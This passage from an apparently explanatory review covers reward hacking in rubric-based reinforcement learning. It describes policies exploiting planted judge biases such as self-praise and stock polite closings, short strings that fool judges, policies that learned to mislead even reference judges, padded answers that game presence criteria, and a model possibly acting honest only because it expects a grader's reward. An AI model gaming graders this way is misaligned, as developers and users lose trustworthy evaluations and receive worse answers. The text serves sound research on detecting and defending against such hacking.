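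GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. This suggests that the policy learned to write responses that touch on many relevant topics, rather than a single trick like the word "Certainly". Such responses give a lenient judge more near misses to accept. The mixes may have differed more than these results show, though, because language models both described and classified the errors, and may have used the same few descriptions for different mistakes.

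### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows when the policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both problems with a test environment called CHERRL. One judge scores the response on the rubric, and a second looks for a feature that the researchers have chosen. The training reward is

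$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The researchers record the clean score separately, so they can see when the policy starts raising its reward through the feature alone.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of prompts with precise instructions. They did four runs on each set, and in each run they gave the judge a different bias: towards certain words, a warm tone, self-praise or a fixed format. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, and the researchers suspect that the favoured feature was too rare in those two runs for the policy to discover it in time.

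The researchers count hacking as starting at the step where the training reward has clearly separated from the clean score and the feature has become common in high-scoring responses.

| Prompts | Feature that earns the bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Closing such as "feel free to ask" | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
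| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio is calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It compares the odds of finding the feature in responses that did the task well with the odds in the rest. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups, and a ratio of 0.5 means its odds are half as high in the good responses.

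Policies found biases sooner when the rewarded feature often accompanied good answers. Training makes good responses more likely, so a polite closing that often comes with them also becomes more common and receives the bonus more often. Self-praise tended to accompany worse answers, so the clean score discouraged it for hundreds of steps. This fits the arithmetic results, where a trigger's effect depended on how common it was and on the quality of the responses containing it. With only six runs, the pattern is suggestive, and "empower" is an exception because it had the highest odds ratio but only the third-earliest onset.

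The onset also came earlier when Wang and colleagues raised the bonus. For the "feel free" closing, it moved from step 133 at a bonus of 0.3 to step 91 at 0.5 and step 70 at 1.0. Features usually spread quickly once a policy had found them, but the three-part structure spread slowly, probably because it was hard to write. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

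Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and only 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The runs with the word and tone biases scored 44.4 and 43.2. On IFBench, which tests precise instructions, the self-praise run scored 23.7 and the clean run 33.3. Moonshot's rules for Kimi K2 forbid self-praise, and these results suggest the ban is worthwhile.

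CHERRL's bonus of half the maximum rubric score is probably larger than most real biases, and a real judge's biases overlap. CHERRL is therefore better evidence about which biases a policy finds first than about how much damage an ordinary judge will do.

### Stronger judges

The simplest remedy is a better judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, a better judge cut the exploitation rate by more than half and prevented most of the late decline on HealthBench. But it costs more, because the judge has to score every response at every step. The reference judge that Yang and colleagues used cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it only for periodic checks. A stronger judge also doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

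Even the best models make mistakes with detailed rubrics. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on research reports and coding tasks and found substantial noise in the verdicts of leading models. Majority voting over several verdicts consistently helped, but each extra vote helped less. Voting can only cancel errors that vary from one vote to the next, so if a judge always accepts "Take care with delicate carpets" as a recommendation to do a patch test, the majority vote will accept it too.

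Developers can also train a judge to resist known exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned a judge on short strings that had fooled it. The average number of wrong passes during training fell from 655 to 42, and eight collapses no longer happened. But a new search found other strings that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### The self-internalisation gap

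A developer who can't afford a better judge for training could at least stop before the decline. The training judge's score isn't a useful guide to when to stop, because it peaked at or near the last checkpoint in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs. They propose a signal called the self-internalisation gap, which doesn't require a judge.

At each check, the policy sees the rubric along with the prompt and writes ten responses. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds each response with and without the rubric in view:

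$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, given either the prompt alone or the prompt and rubric together. If $\ell$ is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.3, so removing the rubric makes a typical token about 26% less likely.

When the policy is shown the carpet rubric, it will probably mention the patch test. If it learns during training to do so without seeing the rubric, $\Delta$ moves towards zero. If it instead learns to write near misses that the judge accepts, its responses without the rubric stop getting closer to those it writes with the rubric, and $\Delta$ levels off or falls.

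The method relies on the policy writing good responses when it can see the rubric. Before any training, the panel gave the medical policy 0.75 out of 1 for responses it wrote with the rubric visible. Without the rubric, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never scored above about 0.38.

Within each run, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, $\Delta$ and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, across three policy sizes, stopping at the peak in $\Delta$ would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 from the panel's best score. Stopping at the training judge's peak would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

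These savings are small because the declines were small. The signal would be more useful in a run that collapses. It measures progress towards responses that satisfy the rubric, so it does not show whether the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

### Inspecting the training logs

Another way to catch hacking is to have a language model read the logs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the prompts, responses, rubrics and overall scores from each step, but has no access to the clean score or the planted bias. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and counts how often the suspected feature appears. It then narrows the search to the steps where the feature spread.

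The better of its two versions detected the hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the three-part structure, which spread too gradually to have a clear onset. Each inspection cost about five cents. A simpler monitor that examined a fixed sample of steps one at a time missed three of the six, including the polite closings and the "feel free" closings. A single polite closing looks normal, and the problem is visible only when every response has one.

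The agent was less reliable about the cause of hacking than about its timing. For example, it attributed the "feel free" run to growing length, even though it listed the phrase as evidence. The evaluation covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it cannot measure a false-alarm rate. All six runs also involved a feature that a program can count. The near misses in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs have no such feature, so an agent would have to find them by judging the responses against the criteria, the task the training judge got wrong.

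### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues use a method they call Rubric Dropout, which changes the criteria that count toward the reward at each step, unlike stopping early or reading logs, which leave the reward unchanged.

To measure how bad the problem was without it, they first trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on prompts from other benchmarks, and both GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the responses. On the hard part of HealthBench, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, a test of questions about research, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak to around 46% at step 600. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with learned reward models. Late in training, the responses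 were largely templates of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on the science prompts every response reached the length limit.

Dropout removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step, always leaving at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. The same criteria apply to all 16 responses to a prompt, because otherwise a response could score higher just by being graded on easier ones. The selection changes the next time the prompt comes up. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra judging.

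On average, dropping criteria at random keeps the same responses ahead and only scales their leads, and GRPO removes that scaling. But it adds more noise to some responses' rewards than to others'. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 1 point, one on a single criterion and the other on four criteria worth 0.25 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both keep an average lead of 0.5. But the lead on one criterion is always 0 or 1, while the lead spread over four is between 0.25 and 0.75 seven times in eight. The policy therefore gets a steadier reward for being better in several ways than for exploiting one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not established that it explains their results.

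The table gives the reference judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had begun:

| Policy | Test | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench (hard) | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench (hard) | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HealthBench (hard) | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
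| Qwen3-1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8B policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so dropout would help much less if a developer could stop training at the peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse on HealthBench than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what matters.

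The medical gains are also less certain than they look in the table, because nearly every figure comes from one training run. The exception is the 4B medical policy with half the criteria dropped, which the researchers trained twice. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, which is no better than the 23.2 scored without dropout. The 8B policy's gains of 6 to 7 points on ResearchQA are more convincing because they are about twice as large as the difference between those two runs.

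Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because one can still reward a shortcut after the other is dropped. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons. The largest gain came from the 4B medical policy, but in the other pair of runs with that policy, ordinary dropout scored higher, at 26.2 to 25.1.

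Putting more weight on the criteria whose verdicts vary most within a group lowered the 8B policy's medical score to 27.0, below the score without dropout. This may be because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

Dropout does not correct the judge's mistakes. With half the criteria dropped, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, still wrongly credited 37% of the criteria on HealthBench, compared with 40% without dropout, according to the reference judge's verdicts. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that dropout does not fix defects in the rubric either, and proposes repairing rubrics before training starts.

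### Reference judges are models too

Every reference judge in these experiments is a language model. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in their judge couldn't explain the results, because it would shift the judge's whole score curve up or down rather than make it fall while the training score rises. They acknowledge that a judge whose errors change as the policy changes could produce such a divergence.

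Human checks were limited. In Wang and colleagues' study, two authors graded responses from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. In Mahmoud and colleagues' work, the experts graded responses from other models. *MetaRubric* (2026) also uses several reference judges, in its case to evaluate a method for revising criteria during training. Using several judges helps less if they share the same weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

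They also describe an experiment in which the reference judge failed. Policies trained with ordinary judges learned to exploit those judges, and the reference judge detected this. But policies trained with judges that reason before answering learned to write responses that misled the reference judge as well. One of these policies won 89.6% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where the graders are also language models.

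## When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still give the worse response the higher score. Suppose a developer deletes the last criterion of the carpet rubric, "Makes no false claim". The other four criteria have a total weight of 2.7. Response A, which is accurate but untidy and leaves out the patch test, earns 1.7/2.7, or 0.63. Response B, which wrongly says that hot water does not harm wool, earns full marks. The judge may be able to detect that error, since hot water shrinks wool, but none of the remaining criteria covers it, so the false claim does not lower the reward.

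In this failure, the response loses a quality that no criterion covers. When the rubric had a Pitfall criterion, giving it more weight put A ahead. But a developer can't reweight a missing criterion, and a stronger judge would return the same four verdicts.

An omission also changes what the policy is rewarded for writing. Suppose an extra sentence has a 30% chance of meeting another criterion weighted at 0.7 and a 20% chance of being false. Without the Pitfall, the sentence raises the expected reward by 0.3 × 0.7/2.7, or 0.078, and the risk of error doesn't reduce that gain. With the Pitfall weighted at 0.9, the expected gain is 0.058 and the expected loss is 0.050, so adding the sentence raises the expected reward by only 0.008. Even then, false claims after the first carry no further penalty, because a response can fail the criterion only once.

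### The same judges with and without the rubric

To separate the rubric's omissions from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models from their reference panel compare responses both with and without the rubric. The panel compared the untrained model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. By majority vote of the three judges, excluding ties, judging with and without the rubric produced the same winner on only 28% of prompts.

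In the comparison without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The changes in the table come from unrounded scores.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
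| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, the quality that a list of required facts measures best. The answers grew from about 2,100 to about 5,800 characters.

Overall quality fell less with a better training judge. By GPT-5.4's ratings, it fell in medicine by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Some of the remaining loss may come from judge error, because GPT-OSS-120B also gave undeserved credit during training. But the training judge's errors can't explain why the panel ranked the trained policy above the untrained model when it used the rubric and below it when it didn't.

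### What the criteria counted

Mahmoud and colleagues then had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria, which a response meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria, which it meets by avoiding something, carried 8.6%. The model could not classify the rest.

| What the criterion checks | Type | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
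|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Has a safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids certain content | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

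Overall, the policy met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight after training, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the absence criteria, down from 51.6%. At these weights, a one-point rise on presence criteria more than offsets a ten-point fall on absence criteria.

Disclaimers, which a policy can supply with a stock sentence, rose most. Specific statements rose least among the factual criteria. Earning credit for one requires knowledge of a particular fact, for example that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy.

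That type of criterion does check truth, since a response that states the opposite should fail. Half of the rubric's weight is therefore on getting particular facts right, but only the listed ones. A policy can add ten sentences to raise its chance of matching one listed fact, and errors in the other nine are very unlikely to lower its score.

The researchers also extracted the factual claims from the answers and compared answers to the same prompt from eight points in training. Answers that met more presence criteria than usual for their prompt tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more wrong claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong was essentially uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that optimising for presence criteria made answers longer, and so added wrong claims, without raising the error rate.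 The added errors still matter because a patient may act on any one of them.

Rubrics tend to check for the presence of correct content rather than the absence of mistakes, because correct content is easier to list. Someone who knows how to clean a carpet can write down in a minute what a good answer should include, but could not list every way to get it wrong. A response could recommend hot water, a hot iron, a wire brush or bleach mixed with ammonia, and a criterion against one of these would miss the others. The criterion "Makes no false claim" covers them all, but it requires the judge to check every sentence against its own knowledge instead of looking for one fact. Reference answers probably add to the imbalance, since a good answer shows a rubric writer what to include but not which mistakes to warn against.

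### How far the evidence goes

In these results, meeting more presence criteria coincided with longer and worse answers, but this doesn't show that the imbalance caused the decline. As a next step, Mahmoud and colleagues propose testing this directly by adding absence criteria, or giving them more weight, and training again. They trained only one policy in each setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. Gunjal and colleagues' earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt that the imbalance was the cause, since removing the Pitfalls from their rubrics did not lower their policy's HealthBench score. But HealthBench gives most of its weight to presence criteria, so its score may not reflect what the Pitfalls prevent.

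Even the judges without a rubric had a prompt that defined the five qualities and instructed them to count false claims. It also instructed them to score a response listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That rule is sensible, but it describes the trained policy's failing almost exactly, so a neutral prompt might have produced a smaller gap. No physicians compared whole answers.

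When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, overall quality fell much less, by 0.24 points, and correctness fell by 0.42. The judges with and without a rubric agreed on 58.5% of prompts. The researchers suggest that the effects are weaker because absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics. This may explain why the judges agreed more often, but not why quality fell less, because the policy had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases and the researchers used HealthBench's only for testing. A likelier reason seems to be that the answers to HealthBench prompts also grew less, to about 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8.

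### Graders that prefer the imitation

A rubric can also give no credit for restraint. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) removed one section at a time, such as the abstract or the introduction, from published computer science papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each wrote replacements of about the same length, and each judged replacements against the originals. When the researchers asked only which version was better, the judges chose the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges used a standard rubric generated by a language model for that section, the replacement scored higher every time.

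The generated rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A section that summarises the whole paper satisfies such a list, while an introduction loses marks if its author deliberately left out a result. Like the medical rubrics, these rewarded completeness and had no criterion for how well the author chose what to include. The researchers assume that the published section is the better one, which is reasonable for papers selected for their quality but won't hold for every section.

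*On slop*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller test that supports the same conclusion. The author ranked human passages against a model's rewrites without knowing which was which, and preferred the human text in 90% of cases. A language model judge preferred it in 5%. The human ranking reflects only one person's taste, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

Meta's remedy uses expert writing to find what the rubric lacks. A language model examines cases where a model's section outscored the expert's, then revises the instructions for generating rubrics so that the expert's section scores higher. On papers left out of this process, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human-written sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for model-written ones. The revised rubrics reward concision, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

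The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on rubrics of this kind, looked for remaining faults, generated a second set of rubrics to catch them, and trained again. They used a third set only for testing. In the table, the human originals score 10.

| Policy | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
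| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

In the first round, the policy overtook the human authors on the rubrics it was training on but lost a third of its score on criteria those rubrics left out. The second round recovered the loss by adding the missing criteria to the reward. The third column is better evidence of general improvement, because the policy never trained on the rubrics in that column.

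Oddly, the second set ranks six other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, above the human authors, with scores from 10.3 to 11.5. The researchers built it to expose the faults of one particular policy, and it seems to reveal little about the faults of others.

Even expert-based rubrics missed features that a few lines of code can measure, such as sentence length. In a parallel experiment on continuing stories, training raised the rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2, but the policy's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the original authors averaged 17. The researchers then added a program that rewards similarity to the author's writing in such features. The average fell to about 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the score did not reflect the difference. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6. The researchers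 think their training judge was too weak for that task.

When Meta announced the work in September 2026, team member Jason Weston wrote on X, "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that only 38 human judgements support this. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained policy to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. These margins are large, but the judges had developed the method themselves. The result is good evidence that training improved this model's writing. It doesn't show that the model writes as well as the experts or better than other leading models, since Meta made those comparisons only with its own rubrics.

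### Adding the missing criteria

The simplest way to fix an omission is to add the missing criterion, but someone has to notice the fault first. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), Mahmoud and colleagues report that their policies fooled the judge by producing stray artefacts and long evaluations of their own answers. The researchers added criteria against such behaviour to the reward, much as Moonshot did for Kimi K2. They also trained a rubric writer on expert examples and a judge on human verdicts, and report that the whole method significantly improved instruction following.

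OnlineRubrics, a 2025 method that several of Mahmoud's team helped develop, looks for new faults during training by comparing pairs of responses and turning their differences into criteria, on the grounds that rubric writers can't anticipate habits the policy develops later. But the comparison can't reveal a fault that both responses share. If both responses to the carpet question recommend hot water, comparing them won't suggest a criterion against it.

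Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, object that such methods depend on whatever responses happen to be available, and they go looking for bad ones. Before any training, their system attacks each rubric and repairs it:

1. A language model writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious fault.
2. The judge checks that the response really does get full marks, and a separate quality judge checks that the fault is real and serious.
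3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model confirms that the other valid criteria are intact.

The cycle of attack and repair continues for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row bring no change. In one example, the rubric checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France. The attacker writes a response that names Paris but places it in Asia, and the repair adds a check for that error. The repaired rubric catches this response but may not catch one that gets the population wrong.

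Across nine sets of preference pairs, rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt picked the better response 70.1% of the time. Repairing the rubrics raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method, *Chasing the Tail*'s refinement on excellent responses. Most of the gain depended on having the attacker write out deliberately bad responses. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults and 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate faults. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so most repairs must have sharpened or replaced criteria.

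The researchers also trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts with each kind of rubric. The repaired rubrics gave the best results on 13 of 15 measures, but the size of the benefit varied. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 24.3% with repaired rubrics and 18.2% with unrepaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 42.4% and 41.7%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues rightly call the length-corrected results indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since they did not measure whether the policies still exploited omissions.

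*MetaRubric* uses the policy's errors during training to adjust the rubric, but it mostly addresses the judge's mistakes. Fan and Yoon deleted the content that a criterion required from 1,000 responses and found that GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time. Their method therefore gives a criterion the lowest of three scores: whether the response meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. After each stage of training, it moves weight towards the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, within limits that keep a minor criterion from outranking a vital one. It also rewrites vague criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

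The revision rule doesn't allow any of these steps to add a requirement, because a rubric that follows the policy's responses too closely could drift towards whatever the policy already does. But this also means that a quality missing from the first rubric never gets its own criterion.

Several models scored 6.0 to 20.4 points higher on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, when trained with MetaRubric than with ordinary GRPO and a fixed judge. On the hard part of HealthBench, the gains were 2.5 to 3.2 points. These results don't isolate the effect of adapting the rubric, because MetaRubric also rewards answers from which a small model can recover key facts.

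Ye and Benton (2026) train against a proxy reward until over-optimisation begins, then pause to collect written feedback from experts on a small number of the policy's outputs. They use this feedback to update the proxy before they resume training. They tested the method on tasks such as creative writing. An expert who reads the policy's current outputs can object to a fault that nobody had thought to list, which a model working from the old criteria may miss. However, experts have to give new feedback every time the policy changes.

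### Can a list be complete?

A list of criteria can be nearly complete for a narrow task. If a user asks for three steps in under 50 words, a program can check both requirements, and little else about the format is left to specify. For open questions, every repair so far has responded to a fault that a person or model had already found. Rubric Armor stops when its attacker runs out of successful attacks, and Meta's method stops when its optimiser finds no more difference between the policy and the experts, but omissions can remain in both cases. An attacker that gets seven rounds on a prompt also searches far less than a policy that writes many thousands of responses in training and learns to repeat what scores well.

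A developer can make any rubric technically complete by adding one more criterion, "Has no other serious fault". The judge then has to find faults without being told what to look for, which is the kind of overall judgement that rubrics were meant to replace.

MetaRubric includes something close to this in its reward. Besides the criteria, the judge rates how well evidence supports the response's claims as a whole, $U$, and gives a quality score $Q$, which is the lowest of its ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. If $s$ is the normalised score from the criteria, the reward from the rubric is

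$$\min(s,\ U)\cdot\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

With the shortened carpet rubric, $s$ is 0.63 for A and 1 for B. Suppose the judge gives both a $Q$ of 0.8, marking A down for disorder and B for length. It finds all of A's claims sound and gives it a $U$ of 1, but gives B a $U$ of 0.5 because of the hot water. A's reward is then 0.57 and B's is 0.45, so the better response wins although no criterion mentions false claims. If the judge fails to detect the problem with using hot water on wool and gives B a $U$ of 1, B's reward rises to 0.90 and B wins.

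An overall judgement can also bring back the biases towards length and formatting that Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics partly to avoid. Once the rating is part of the reward, the policy can increase its reward by exploiting these biases.

When judges have no rubric, their preferences depend heavily on what they are asked. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges preferred the shorter and more accurate answers, while Meta's preferred the model's imitation of a paper to the real paper. The tasks were different, and Meta held length roughly equal. But Mahmoud's judges also had instructions to look for errors and padding, whereas Meta's only had to say which section was better. An overall judgement seems to be most useful when it comes with a few general warnings, but those warnings are themselves a short rubric, which also leaves things out. Meta's judges would have needed a warning about sections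 that try to cover the whole paper, and the researchers discovered this only by comparing the models' sections with the experts'.

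## Whether the model learns the quality or the grader

If a rubric covers everything important and the judge applies it without mistakes, a high score means the policy writes good responses to the training prompts. The score doesn't show what the policy has learned that makes it write them. This matters when a user asks something unlike the training prompts, or when no judge will score the answer.

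### Three things one reward can teach

The carpet rubric gives credit for "Says to test a hidden patch". A policy can learn to earn that credit in at least three ways. It may learn the quality behind the criterion, which is caution before an irreversible step. It may learn a surface feature, adding the sentence "Test a hidden patch first" to every answer about cleaning. Or it may learn to work out what the judge is likely to check and supply that.

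All three policies suggest the patch test for a wool carpet and get the same reward. They behave differently elsewhere:

| Situation | Learned caution | Learned the sentence | Learned to please the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine on a wool carpet, as in training | Suggests a patch test | Suggests a patch test | Suggests a patch test |
| Wine on a glass table | Doesn't mention one | Suggests one anyway | Suggests one if it expects credit |
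| A script to rename 5,000 photos | Says to try it on copies first | Gives no such warning | Warns if it expects credit |
| Wool carpet, but the policy believes the judge marks down warnings | Suggests a patch test | Suggests a patch test | Leaves it out |

Changing the subject of the request distinguishes a policy that has learned caution from one that has learned the stock sentence. It doesn't reliably identify a policy that has learned to please the judge, because that policy may correctly predict that a judge would want copies of the photos. To identify it, a researcher has to change the policy's predictions about the judge while keeping the user's needs the same.

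A real policy can have learned some of each, in different proportions for different kinds of prompt. The self-internalisation gap can't separate them, since it measures only how close the policy has come to the answers it writes with the rubric in view. The reward can't separate them either when they produce the same responses. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a LessWrong post, argues that what training settles on can depend on which strategies the starting model happens to try first. If the starting model already gives sensible warnings about both photos and carpets, training on carpets will probably reinforce that general caution.

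### How the wording of criteria reaches behaviour

A rubric's writer can name a specific item, such as "Says to test a hidden patch", or a general quality, such as "Warns before any step that can't be undone". Anthropic compared the two approaches in 2023 using Constitutional AI. It trained models either on a set of principles targeting particular traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, or on a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models trained on the single principle became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, although the principle didn't mention it. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

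*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment at OpenAI that used a separate rubric for each prompt. A language model wrote conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve fields. In one conversation, a user can't find a study on turmeric for Crohn's disease that the assistant cited earlier. A good response clearly retracts the claim, invents no new citations, and offers only claims that the user can check.

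The team replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the ordinary mixture using the same amount of computation. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of honesty, reward hacking, health advice and similar matters, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

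The conversations alone might have produced these gains, because they put the model in unusual and difficult situations. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations with a generic reward for helpfulness and following instructions. On ten representative evaluations, this model did not improve significantly over the baseline, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven.

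This is good evidence that the qualities a reward measures affect the policy's behaviour, even on tasks outside the training data. It is weaker evidence about the wording of individual criteria, because the two rewards differ in two ways. One reward lists traits such as truthfulness, and its criteria also specify what each trait requires in a particular conversation. Testing a third reward, with equally detailed criteria for helpfulness, would show how much of the gain came from the detail.

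Developers can't rely on a benchmark to detect every effect of rewording a rubric. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that rubric edits that pass a benchmark can still shift a judge's preferences on other kinds of prompt, and that the shift carries over into a policy trained on the judge's labels.

### The case for transferable skill

If a policy had learned only phrases that satisfy medical criteria, training on medicine should do little for its behaviour on programming tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by restricting the trait conversations to health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. On impossible coding tasks, where the only way to pass the tests is to cheat, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

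The transfer also worked in the other direction. A model trained on the trait conversations, excluding any from health or science, still improved on health evaluations, some of which use physicians' rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues' policies also improved on multiple-choice science questions, which is weaker evidence of the same thing, since multiple-choice tests give no credit for disclaimers.

It is harder to rule out that the model learned to please graders. Many of the 53 evaluations also use graders, and a model that recognises a test of honesty can answer honestly because it expects the grader to reward that. The coding result is some evidence against this explanation, because the most obvious graders on those tasks are the tests, which the model could pass by cheating. But a capable model might also recognise an impossible task as a test for cheating.

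The researchers also prompted the models to act as a careless medical adviser. Across five health and mental health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for a careful adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09. A policy that supplies whatever the context seems to call for should have followed both prompts, so the trait-trained model's smaller drop fits better with a learned quality.

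A second test of persistence is less informative. After further training on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model lost much less of its score on alignment questions than a comparison model did (0.07 against 0.46). But the comparison model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so any reinforcement learning might have had this effect, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

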